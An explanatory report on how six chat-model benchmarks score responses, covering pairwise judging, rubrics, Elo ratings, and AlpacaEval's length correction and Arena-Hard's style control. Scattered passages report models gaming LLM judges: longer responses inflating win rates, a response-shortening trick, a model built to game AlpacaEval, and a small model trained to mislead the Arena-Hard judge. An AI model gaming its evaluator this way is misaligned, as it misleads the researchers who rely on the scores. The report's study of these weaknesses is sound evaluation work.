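# How AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard, WritingBench, EQ-Bench 3, GPQA Diamond and HealthBench measure chat models

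## The six tests and the ways a response gets a score

This report covers six public tests of chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard cover general helpfulness, WritingBench covers writing, EQ-Bench 3 covers empathy, GPQA Diamond covers science, and HealthBench covers health advice. Researchers often run these tests to find out whether a new training method has improved a model.

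A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of raw writing. At that stage it can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers then apply post-training to make it useful, for instance by giving it good answers to imitate or rewarding it for answers that people like. Someone with a new post-training procedure (a "training method" from here on) has one model from before and one from after, and wants to know whether the second is better, and at what.

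In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues further trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,000 writing samples. Its score on their own test rose from 5.64 to 7.44 out of 10. An automatic grader had picked those samples from a pool twice the size, and the same grader then scored the trained model, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write what that grader scores highly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison in empathy research, using EQ-Bench 3 alongside two other tests of emotional support.

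All six tests consist of prompts, the messages that the tested model has to answer. In five of them, another language model, the judge, grades the answers. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the judge compares each answer with one from a baseline, a fixed model that answered the same prompts. Each test's designers chose its baseline, and researchers compare their model with it both before and after training.

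### Three ways of scoring

In a pairwise comparison the judge receives one prompt with two responses and reports which response is better.

Suppose a prompt asks for a two-sentence apology to a neighbour for a broken fence. Response A has two sentences, and response B fills a page. The judge rules that A is better, so the model that wrote A gets one win.

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against the baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out two convenient properties of win rates: a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Comparing responses is also easier than marking them individually. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes for their public website because it is hard to set a consistent marking scale across many different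 people. The drawback is that a win rate is only relative, so a bad response can still win against another bad one.

In rubric grading, the judge receives one response instead of two, along with a list of criteria, sometimes with weights. The example here adapts one from the version of *HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run tests from the UK AI Security Institute. The user is a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin.

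The criteria give points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (+5), giving safety monitoring instructions (+7), addressing the fear of needles (+6) and leaving dosing to a doctor (+4). They deduct points for inventing clinical information (−8) and being too technical (−2). A response that invents clinical information and doesn't address the fear of needles, but is otherwise fine, gets 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 of 22 possible points, or 0.36.

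Unlike a win or a loss, a rubric shows where a response lost points, but the score depends heavily on who wrote the criteria. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench. For WritingBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 generated five criteria for each prompt, and human annotators reviewed them.

The third way is to match a fixed answer, as in a school exam with multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a model has to choose which of four listed gases is the densest at room temperature, and the answer key has C. A response that ends with "ANSWER: C" scores 1, and one that ends with any other letter scores 0.

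A short program can score the answers, so no judge's taste affects the result, and the average over all questions is the model's accuracy. However, the method only works where a correct answer exists and fits the format. Chiang and colleagues note that for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. The chosen letter also doesn't show the model's reasoning, and guessing among four options yields about 25%.

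EQ-Bench 3 uses two methods, a rubric score and a rating from pairwise comparisons. In the EQ-Bench repository, Mistral Medium 3 has a rubric score of 83.7 out of 100 and a rating of 1273, while Mistral Large has a rubric score of 76.8 and a rating of 1127. According to the repository, the ratings separate models much better, especially strong ones, but they cost about $10 to $20 in judging fees, compared with $1.50 for one pass of the rubric.

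### From wins to ratings

Numbers such as 1273 and 1127 are Elo scores, on a scale that comes from chess. The gap between two Elo scores predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. Suppose that A has 1100 and B has 1000. The exponent is then −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so the probability that A wins is 1/1.56, or about 64%. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, 76% when A leads by 200 points, and 91% when A leads by 400. Only the gap matters, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. The 146-point gap between the two Mistral models corresponds to about 70%. This is only approximate because the EQ-Bench judge awards wins by margin and the repository uses a related rating system called TrueSkill.

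The ratings have to be estimated from the votes. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, assumes that the formula holds and finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with e in place of 10, and one unit on their scale equals about 174 Elo points. Chess federations instead adjust a player's rating after each game, which suits players who improve or decline. Chatbot Arena also used to rate models this way, but it switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

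The gap between two models' ratings is an average over whatever mix of prompts people happened to send. It doesn't show that model A may beat model B on programming questions but lose to it on poems.

The formula also converts a win rate into a rating gap, which matters when comparing a model before and after training. A rise from 50% to 55% against the baseline corresponds to about 35 Elo points, while a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to about 130. The same gain of five percentage points can therefore represent different amounts of improvement, depending on how strong the model already was relative to the baseline.

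### Chatbot Arena, the human yardstick

Most of these tests use a model instead of human graders, so someone has to check that the model's judgments resemble people's. For general helpfulness, the usual reference is Chatbot Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in spring 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking one answer, declaring a tie, or rejecting both as bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site picks the pair and counts votes towards the ranking only if the models were anonymous. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the votes into ratings.

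Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes on the site from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the ranking, put the total at over 3 million, and Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million.

This size is one reason the site is used as a yardstick. Another is that the prompts come from real users and keep changing, so a developer cannot simply train on the questions. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard". It was the largest public source of human judgments they had, but they expected biases in it, since internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. The public scores are also somewhat selective, because Arena lets companies test unreleased versions under codenames and publishes a version's score only if the company decides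 to release it and it meets Arena's own requirements.

Collecting thousands of human votes on every version of a model takes too long for a researcher testing a new training method, so researchers use cheaper automatic tests. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, estimate that Arena-Hard costs about $20 per model and AlpacaEval about $10. To validate such a test, researchers rank a set of models with it, rank the same models by their Arena ratings, and compute the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 for AlpacaEval across 38 models, after correcting for response length.

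That figure is less reassuring than it looks for a before-and-after comparison. When Li and colleagues repeated the exercise for the same length-corrected test with 20 of the top models on Chatbot Arena, the correlation was 0.92 (0.93 for Arena-Hard). One likely reason for the lower correlation is that models of similar quality are harder to rank than a weak model and a strong one. Two versions of one model, before and after a round of post-training, will often be closer still, so a high correlation across many different models does not establish that a test can tell them apart.

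Chatbot Arena is also the wrong standard for judging some of the six tests. GPQA Diamond is scored with an answer key, so no votes are needed. For HealthBench, the relevant comparison is with physicians. Wu and colleagues checked the WritingBench grader against their own human raters and found 84% agreement.

### The six tests side by side

| Test | Year | Items | Task for the model | Scorer | Unit of the score |
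|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2023; length correction 2024 | 805 instructions | Follow an instruction typical of what users ask a chat model | GPT-4 Turbo, by pairwise comparison with a GPT-4 Turbo baseline | Win rate, 0–100% |
| Arena-Hard | 2024 | 500 prompts | Answer a demanding, mostly technical request from a Chatbot Arena user | A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, by pairwise comparison with a baseline such as GPT-4-0314 | Win rate, 0–100% |
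| WritingBench | 2025 | 1,000 prompts (555 English, 445 Chinese) | Write a text to order, often from supplied material | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a specially trained grader, by rubric | Average mark, 1–10 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 2025 | 45 scenarios | Play a role in a tense personal situation, or analyse one | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by rubric and by pairwise comparison | Rubric score, 0–100, and Elo score |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 198 questions | Choose one of four answers to a graduate-level science question | A program with an answer key | Accuracy, 0–100% |
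| HealthBench | 2025 | 5,000 conversations | Reply to the user's last message about a health matter | GPT-4.1, by a rubric from physicians | Share of possible points, 0–1 |

GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA question set that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes as higher-quality and more challenging. The number of scenarios listed for EQ-Bench 3 comes from LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*, which also reports that most of them run over three turns of pre-written prompts. WritingBench scores also appear on a scale up to 100, because the project multiplies them by ten on its public ranking, according to Ecosyste.ms' *WritingBench* page.

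All six tests require written answers, mostly to a single message or a short conversation. This was the normal format when chat was the main goal of post-training. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how popular tests follow the training practices of their time, and identifies the current focus as agents, which are models that carry out whole tasks inside other software. A training method that makes models better at such tasks may not change their scores on any of the six tests.

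The scorer column matters as much as the test's name, because changing the judge can change one model's score without changing another's. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) identifies GPT-4.1 as the original judge, but Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default. With that judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 0.22 instead of the 0.16 in OpenAI's paper, while GPT-4o's score stays at 0.32.

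The version of the test matters just as much. WritingBench began in March 2025 with 1,239 prompts and a different automatic grader. Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the untrained Qwen model 7.43 on that version. On the current version, the untrained model scores 5.64 and the trained model 7.44. Anyone who compared the untrained model's old score with the trained model's current one would conclude that the training had no effect.

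## Running AlpacaEval 2.0 and correcting for length

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford researchers released in 2023. They wanted to find out quickly whether a change had improved the model, but human raters were slow and expensive. According to *AlpacaEval*, the project's guide on the Python package index, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and took a rater about ten hours. GPT-4 made as many comparisons for about $14 in 24 minutes.

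The first version used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline. GPT-4 beat it in 95.3% of comparisons, which left little room to measure further progress. In January 2024 the developers replaced the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo and named the new version AlpacaEval 2.0. In March 2024 they added the length correction and made it the default.

### The 805 instructions

The developers took the instructions from five existing collections, Self-Instruct, OpenAssistant, Vicuna, Koala and HH-RLHF. A typical instruction is "How did US states get their names?" About a quarter of the instructions come with input text, and the test joins the two into one message.

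The developers meant the mix to resemble what visitors typed into the Alpaca demo. They checked this by also computing win rates on real demo messages, which agreed closely with those from the mix (R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is good evidence about demo users in 2023, but people now give chat models much harder tasks.

Dubois and colleagues describe the instructions as relatively simple and in English. Each one is a single message, so the test doesn't measure how a model handles a long conversation or a correction from the user. It doesn't measure safety either, so a training method could make a model much more willing to help with dangerous requests without lowering its score. It also has no answer key, so a response with a false date loses credit only if the judge detects the error, and the developers found that automatic judges give more weight to style than to factual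 accuracy.

The developers suspect that the simple instructions also make the gap between the best commercial models and open ones look smaller than it is. In a before-and-after comparison, simple instructions could likewise understate the gain from a training method that mainly helps with difficult requests.

### From responses to a win rate

To run the test, a researcher collects one response from the tested model to each of the 805 instructions and saves them in a file. The baseline's responses come with the software. They are from gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023. A single command then starts the grading:

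`alpaca_eval --model_outputs outputs.json`

The software puts each instruction and its two responses into a prompt for the judge, which is the same version of GPT-4 Turbo. It shuffles the order of the responses because judges tend to favour the first one. The judge identifies the better response with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step.

The software awards fractions of a win, based on how strongly the judge prefers one response to the other. The judge is a language model, so it computes a probability for every possible token before it produces one, and OpenAI's interface can return the logarithms of these probabilities. The software uses them to calculate how likely the judge was to name each response. If the probability is 80% for the tested model's response and 20% for the baseline's, the tested model gets 0.8 of a win. Two identical responses get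 half a win each.

The win rate is the average of these numbers over all instructions. If there were only three instructions, and the judge's probabilities for the tested model were 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10, the win rate would be 1.65/3, or 55%. Counting plain verdicts would give two wins out of three, or 67%, because the narrow win would count as much as the clear one. The software also prints a standard error, which indicates how much the win rate might change with a different sample of instructions.

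The AlpacaEval software derives the random order of the two responses from the instruction, so a model's responses from before and after training appear in the same position relative to the baseline's. It also stores every verdict and reuses it when the same pair of responses comes up again. This saves money, but a second run on the same responses will return exactly the same score, so it can't be used to measure how consistent the judge is.

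The researcher chooses the other settings, but the system prompt, sampling settings and limit on response length should be the same for both versions of the model. The developers allow up to 2,000 tokens per response, and a lower limit could cut off one version's longer answers.

### Why length needs a correction

The developers had four people compare two responses to each of about 650 instructions, and checked how often judges agreed with the majority. GPT-4, with the prompt from the first version of AlpacaEval, agreed 69.2% of the time. One human rater agreed with the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer response agreed 62.2% of the time.

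Length therefore helps predict what these raters liked, though the developers think this may partly reflect how they collected the ratings. It stops being useful once people train models to score well, because model developers can raise the raw win rate by making responses longer without making them better.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable that carries part of an effect from cause to outcome. The choice of model affects the judge's preference directly, through the quality of the response, and indirectly, because some models write more. Their correction estimates only the direct effect, by predicting what the win rate would be if the tested model's responses were as long as the baseline's.

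### The regression

The correction uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of an outcome with two possibilities. Here it predicts the judge's preference between the tested model m and the baseline b on an instruction x:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

d = (length of m's response − length of b's response) / (standard deviation of this difference)

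The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, more for positive numbers and less for negative ones. The three terms inside the brackets stand for the model, the length and the instruction.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, captures how much better or worse the tested model is overall. It is the same for every instruction.

The length term depends on d, the difference in length between the model's response and the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the standard deviation is 800 characters, a response 800 characters longer than the baseline's has a d of 1. The function tanh limits the effect of large differences. Its value is 0 when d is 0, about 0.76 when d is 1 and 0.96 when d is 2, and it never goes above 1. This reflects an assumption that the first few hundred extra characters sway the judge more than the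 next few hundred. The coefficient φ is specific to each model and measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for it.

The instruction term allows for the baseline being stronger on some tasks than others. If GPT-4 Turbo is especially good at programming, most models will lose to it on programming questions, and γ_x will be low there. The factor ψ_m − ψ_b measures how closely the tested model follows that general pattern. Including the instruction term makes the estimate of the length effect more precise, because it accounts for some of the variation between instructions. The term itself is not a bias to remove.

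To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero, computes the probability for each instruction from the other two terms, and averages:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

In this invented example, the instruction term is zero for simplicity. The model term is −0.2, so the tested model is slightly worse than the baseline. The length coefficient φ is 0.8, and every response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so d is 1.

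The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. Adding the model term of −0.2 gives 0.41, and logistic(0.41) is about 0.60, so the raw win rate is 60%. Without the length term, logistic(−0.2) is about 0.45, so the corrected win rate is 45%. In this regression, the model's raw lead over the baseline is due to length.

A training method can appear to improve a model when it only makes the responses longer. With the same numbers, suppose the model's responses were as long as the baseline's before training, and the only effect of training was to lengthen them by one standard deviation. The raw win rate would rise from 45% to 60%, while the corrected win rate would stay at 45%.

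The formula also keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. All three terms change sign when the models trade places, so the two win rates add up to 100%, and all three are zero when a model faces itself, so its win rate is 50%. The fitted terms also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even if the judge never compared them directly.

### Fitting the regression and resisting tricks

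The developers fitted the regression in two stages. They first estimated how hard each instruction is by fitting all the models on the leaderboard together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one. They then kept these difficulties fixed and fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, choosing the values that best predicted the judge's recorded preferences. Adding a new model requires only the second stage, so it doesn't change the other models' scores.

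In a before-and-after comparison, the two versions of a model therefore get separate length coefficients. If training changes how length relates to preference in the model's responses, the size of the correction changes too. The average lengths and raw win rates are worth checking before relying heavily on a small difference between two corrected scores.

The fitting procedure also penalises large coefficients, which is called regularisation. This helps to avoid overfitting, where a regression fits random noise in the data. The penalty on the length coefficient φ is also meant to stop people from exploiting the correction.

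Someone could take a model's responses and cut nearly all of them down to a few characters, leaving only the excellent ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The short responses would lose and the others would win, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 responses. The shortened responses had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the correction raised to 25.9% without a penalty on φ. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The penalty had almost no effect on models whose developers weren't trying to cheat.

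Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections. One splits the instructions by whether the tested model wrote more or less than the baseline, then averages the two groups' win rates. It does badly when either group has few instructions, and the shortening trick raised its score by 40.8 points. The other divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The trick raised its score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but its results no longer behave like win rates, and they matched the Chatbot Arena ranking slightly less well than the regression's did.

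### The 2024 experiment with short and long answers

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues gave six models extra instructions about length. For a verbose version they added "Answer with as much detail as possible.", and for a concise version they asked for the shortest answer that still contained the necessary information. If the quality of the content didn't change, a metric unaffected by length would give each model about the same score with either instruction or with neither.

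| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
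| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw score against its own standard responses from 50% to 64.3%, and a request for brevity lowered it to 22.9%. After the length correction, its scores ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. For Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, the prompt's effect almost disappeared.

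The correction worked less well for the others. Claude 2.1's verbose version still scored 12 points higher than its concise version, compared with 15 before the correction. Percentage points understate the improvement somewhat, because the correction also moved Claude's scores closer to 50%, where a point represents a smaller difference in strength. The gap fell from about 200 Elo points to about 115.

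Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful. The experiment can't separate this from leftover length bias. Either way, a change in verbosity alone can move a corrected score by ten points or more, so a training method that makes responses much longer could produce a gain of that size without making the model more capable.

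The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's version of Mistral's small model, which averaged 2,616 characters, dropped eight places as its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The models that fell most were generally open models trained on preference judgments. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the suspicion that such models had exploited the judge's preference for longer responses, since open developers often targeted AlpacaEval.

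Correcting for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase may be due to chance. When Dubois and colleagues tested this by resampling the data, they got a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results of the prompting experiment are a stronger reason to use the correction.

### Remaining limits

The correction removes credit for length even when the length is useful. If a training method teaches a model to include the steps a beginner needs, the model's responses will be longer and better, and the regression may attribute part of the gain to length. Reporting the raw win rate, the corrected win rate and the average response length lets readers see when this could have happened.

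The standard regression corrects only for length. Judges have other biases, for instance toward lists and toward responses that resemble their own. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include terms for these.

A model can rank high on the leaderboard by matching the judge's preferences. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide from a software company, lists the five best ordinary entries, with corrected scores between 75% and 79%. Three of them build on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. GPT-4o scored 57.5% in July 2024, yet few people would choose one of these small models over it for general use. The highest score, 86.5%, belongs to NullModel, which its makers designed to show that the test can be gamed.

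The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is also out of date. It was among the best models in late 2023, but small models that anyone can download now match or beat it on these instructions. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, reports a win rate of 50.2% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The paper's training method raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's win rate from 38.5% to 67.1%.

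A leading model of 2026 would beat GPT-4 Turbo in most comparisons both before and after training, so its win rate could improve on only a few instructions. Researchers can instead supply responses from the model before training as the baseline. A win rate above 50% would then mean that the judge prefers the trained version. However, the length correction would need new instruction difficulties, because the published ones describe how hard it is to beat GPT-4 Turbo.

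### Running the test at the end of 2026

The original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two shutdown dates for it, 26 March 2026 and 23 October 2026, both now past. The two dates caused some confusion, and in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the model had already stopped working in March.

The retirement doesn't affect the baseline, because its 805 responses are saved in a file. Researchers can also still recompute corrected scores for older models from the stored verdicts. But nobody can add a new model to the ranking under the original conditions, and the standard command will fail unless the user chooses another judge.

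The leaderboard has not been updated for almost two years, so it contains none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Klu dates the last update to 27 December 2024, which matches the last code change that Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, recorded in early 2025. The software has had a little maintenance since then, including an option added in August 2025 to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, a page that tracks the project's activity, labels it "stale".

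OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem, because researchers can keep a copy and the software can run it. Any judge has to report token probabilities for the score to work as designed. Without them, the software can count only plain verdicts.

Changing the judge also changes the scores. Dubois and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus. Results from a substitute judge therefore aren't comparable with those on the published leaderboard.

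A before-and-after comparison doesn't need the leaderboard, as long as the same judge grades both versions of the model. The Tsinghua and Tencent researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as their judge. They graded the responses again with GPT-4.1 and found consistent gains, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from one judge's preferences. The software fits the length coefficient to the new judge's preferences, but the instruction difficulties still come from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. Re-estimating them would mean grading the stored responses of many other models with the new judge.

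## Running Arena-Hard and correcting for style

AlpacaEval's simple instructions do little to separate strong models. The team behind Chatbot Arena wanted a harder test, so in April 2024 it released Arena-Hard, which consists of 500 demanding requests from the site's users. Both tests compare a model's responses with a baseline's, but the Arena-Hard judge writes out its reasoning before it decides, and it evaluates each pair of responses twice. The 2024 release is version 0.1. Version 2.0 followed in 2025 with new prompts.

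### Choosing 500 prompts out of 200,000

Li and colleagues automated the selection with a procedure called BenchBuilder so they could repeat it whenever they had new prompts. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. Software then grouped the remaining prompts by meaning into about 4,000 topics.

GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities and gave one point for each:

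- it asks for a specific, well-defined output
- it requires knowledge of a particular field
- it has several parts or levels of depth
- it requires active problem-solving
- it calls for creativity
- it demands technical accuracy
- it relates to a real-world use

The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" has none of these qualities. A question about who was US president in 1975 has four, and a physics exercise about an accelerating aeroplane has six. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video has all seven.

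Li and colleagues discarded every prompt with fewer than six points and every topic with an average below five. (Arena gave the topic cut-off as six when it announced the test.) They picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. The scoring cost about $500.

Li and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's scoring against the majority vote of three other models on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement, which shows only that the models agree with each other. Their comparison with unfiltered prompts is better evidence. They ranked 20 models on each of two random samples of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Those rankings had correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 with the site's own ranking, while the ranking from the selected prompts reached 0.95 under the same conditions.

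The seven qualities favour programming and mathematics, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this tilt toward technical fields. Topics such as "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low on them. A training method that makes a model better at everyday advice may therefore have little effect on its Arena-Hard score.

### From five verdicts to a score

Under its instructions, the judge answers the prompt itself before looking at the two responses. It then compares both responses with its own answer, points out mistakes, and considers whether each is helpful, relevant and concise. It also looks for missing information and, where the task calls for it, creativity. Writing an answer first gives the judge something to check the responses against, but a judge that gets the problem wrong may mark down a correct response.

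The judge ends with one of five verdicts: response A or B is significantly better, A or B is slightly better, or the two are tied. A significant preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*). The software then swaps the order of the two responses and asks the judge again.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the models had to write a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text. GPT-4's tune has two repeated parts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's is shorter and simpler. The judge wrote its own tune and rated GPT-4's slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, noting its more traditional structure.

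Here GPT-4 is the tested model and GPT-3.5 Turbo is the baseline, so that verdict gives GPT-4 one win. If the judge calls a tie when it sees GPT-3.5 Turbo's tune first, each model gets half a win, and GPT-4 has 1.5 wins out of 2 on this prompt, or 75%. If the judge had instead slightly preferred whichever tune came first, that preference would have cancelled out, giving each model one win and GPT-4 a score of 50%.

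Because of the weights, the final score can differ from the share of comparisons that a model wins. Suppose a model wins four comparisons strongly and loses six slightly. It is credited with 12 wins to the baseline's 6, a score of 67%, even though the baseline won most of the comparisons. A training method can therefore raise the score by turning slight wins into strong ones, without winning more comparisons.

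The judge compares each model's answers with the baseline's on 500 prompts, once in each order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Version 0.1 uses a Bradley-Terry fit to turn these verdicts into ratings, then converts the ratings into win rates against the baseline. Because each model is compared only with the baseline, its win rate equals its weighted share of wins.

The software estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded verdicts and recomputing the score. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.7% on version 0.1, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 58%. The verdicts on single prompts are much less stable than the total score. Yorke found that about a fifth of the outcomes changed when the same judge graded the same responses again.

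### Version 2.0

By mid-2024 the best models were already scoring almost 80% against version 0.1's baseline, an early GPT-4 model. Version 2.0 has stronger baselines and a separate set of prompts for creative writing.

| | Version 0.1 | Version 2.0, hard prompts | Version 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 (253 coding, 247 mathematics) | 250 |
| Baseline | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
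| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 officially, GPT-4.1 as an alternative | GPT-4.1 by default |

On the hard prompts, the official score uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control. But Yorke found that the code's default judge is GPT-4.1, so a researcher who runs it without changing the settings may not get the official score.

GPT-4.1 may also be a biased judge. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper about a training method, notes that GPT-4.1's top seven models on version 2.0 all came from OpenAI. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although the two were 1st and 34th on Chatbot Arena at the time. The rankings could differ because the hard prompts are all coding and mathematics, but a gap that large suggests that GPT-4.1 prefers OpenAI's models.

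Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The May 2024 GPT-4o scored 79.2% on version 0.1, while *RLBFF* reports 12.2% for the same model on version 2.0, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and no style control. The prompts, baseline and judge all differed between the two results.

A score labelled only "Arena-Hard" could come from either version. EvalScope, a widely used collection of tests, still lists version 0.1 with its original baseline and no style control. Its default judge is gpt-4-1106-preview, which is no longer available.

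For a before-and-after comparison, the better version is usually the one where the model scores near 50% before training. A model far below the baseline loses nearly every comparison both before and after training, so most prompts give little information about the change. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored only 5.7% on the hard prompts of version 2.0, and one of the training runs in *RLBFF* raised this to 11.9%. That gain equals about 140 Elo points, the same as a rise from 50% to 69%.

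A model can also score well on the creative-writing prompts by misleading the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model that won about 90% of these comparisons this way and ranked above much stronger models.

### Style control step by step

Style control began on Chatbot Arena. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They suspected that voters were rewarding long responses and attractive formatting. When they corrected for both, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena-Hard applies the same method to its judge's verdicts.

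The software first measures four features of each response:

- its length in tokens
- the density of headings
- the density of bold text
- the density of lists

The last three are types of markdown, the simple code that chat models use to format text. Density here means the number of these elements relative to the length of the response.

For each pair of responses, the software divides the difference in a feature by the sum:

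difference = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

The division makes the difference proportional. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, so their difference is about 0.02. Responses of 20 and 40 tokens are also 20 tokens apart, but one is twice as long, so their difference is 0.33. AlpacaEval's length correction uses the absolute gap, so it treats both pairs alike.

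After rescaling the four differences so that their effects are comparable, the software adds them to the Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic[(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

The β values are the strengths of the two models. Each z is one of the rescaled differences, and its γ measures how strongly that feature affects the judge's verdict. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together to best predict the recorded verdicts.

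The software calculates the corrected score by dropping the four style terms and converting the difference in strength back into a win rate. This score estimates how often the model would beat the baseline if their responses had the same length and the same density of headings, bold text and lists.

As with AlpacaEval's correction, a model can win most of its comparisons and still get a corrected score below 50%.

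AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, but Arena-Hard uses one set of γ values for all models. Those values depend on which models' verdicts are in the regression. *RLBFF* reports that rerunning the official scoring script, without generating new responses, gave DeepSeek-R1 a score of 50.1% instead of the published 58.0%. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 35.6% instead of 43.5%. The script had used the verdicts stored on the local computer, which differed from those behind the published ranking. The uncorrected scores were the same wherever the script was run.

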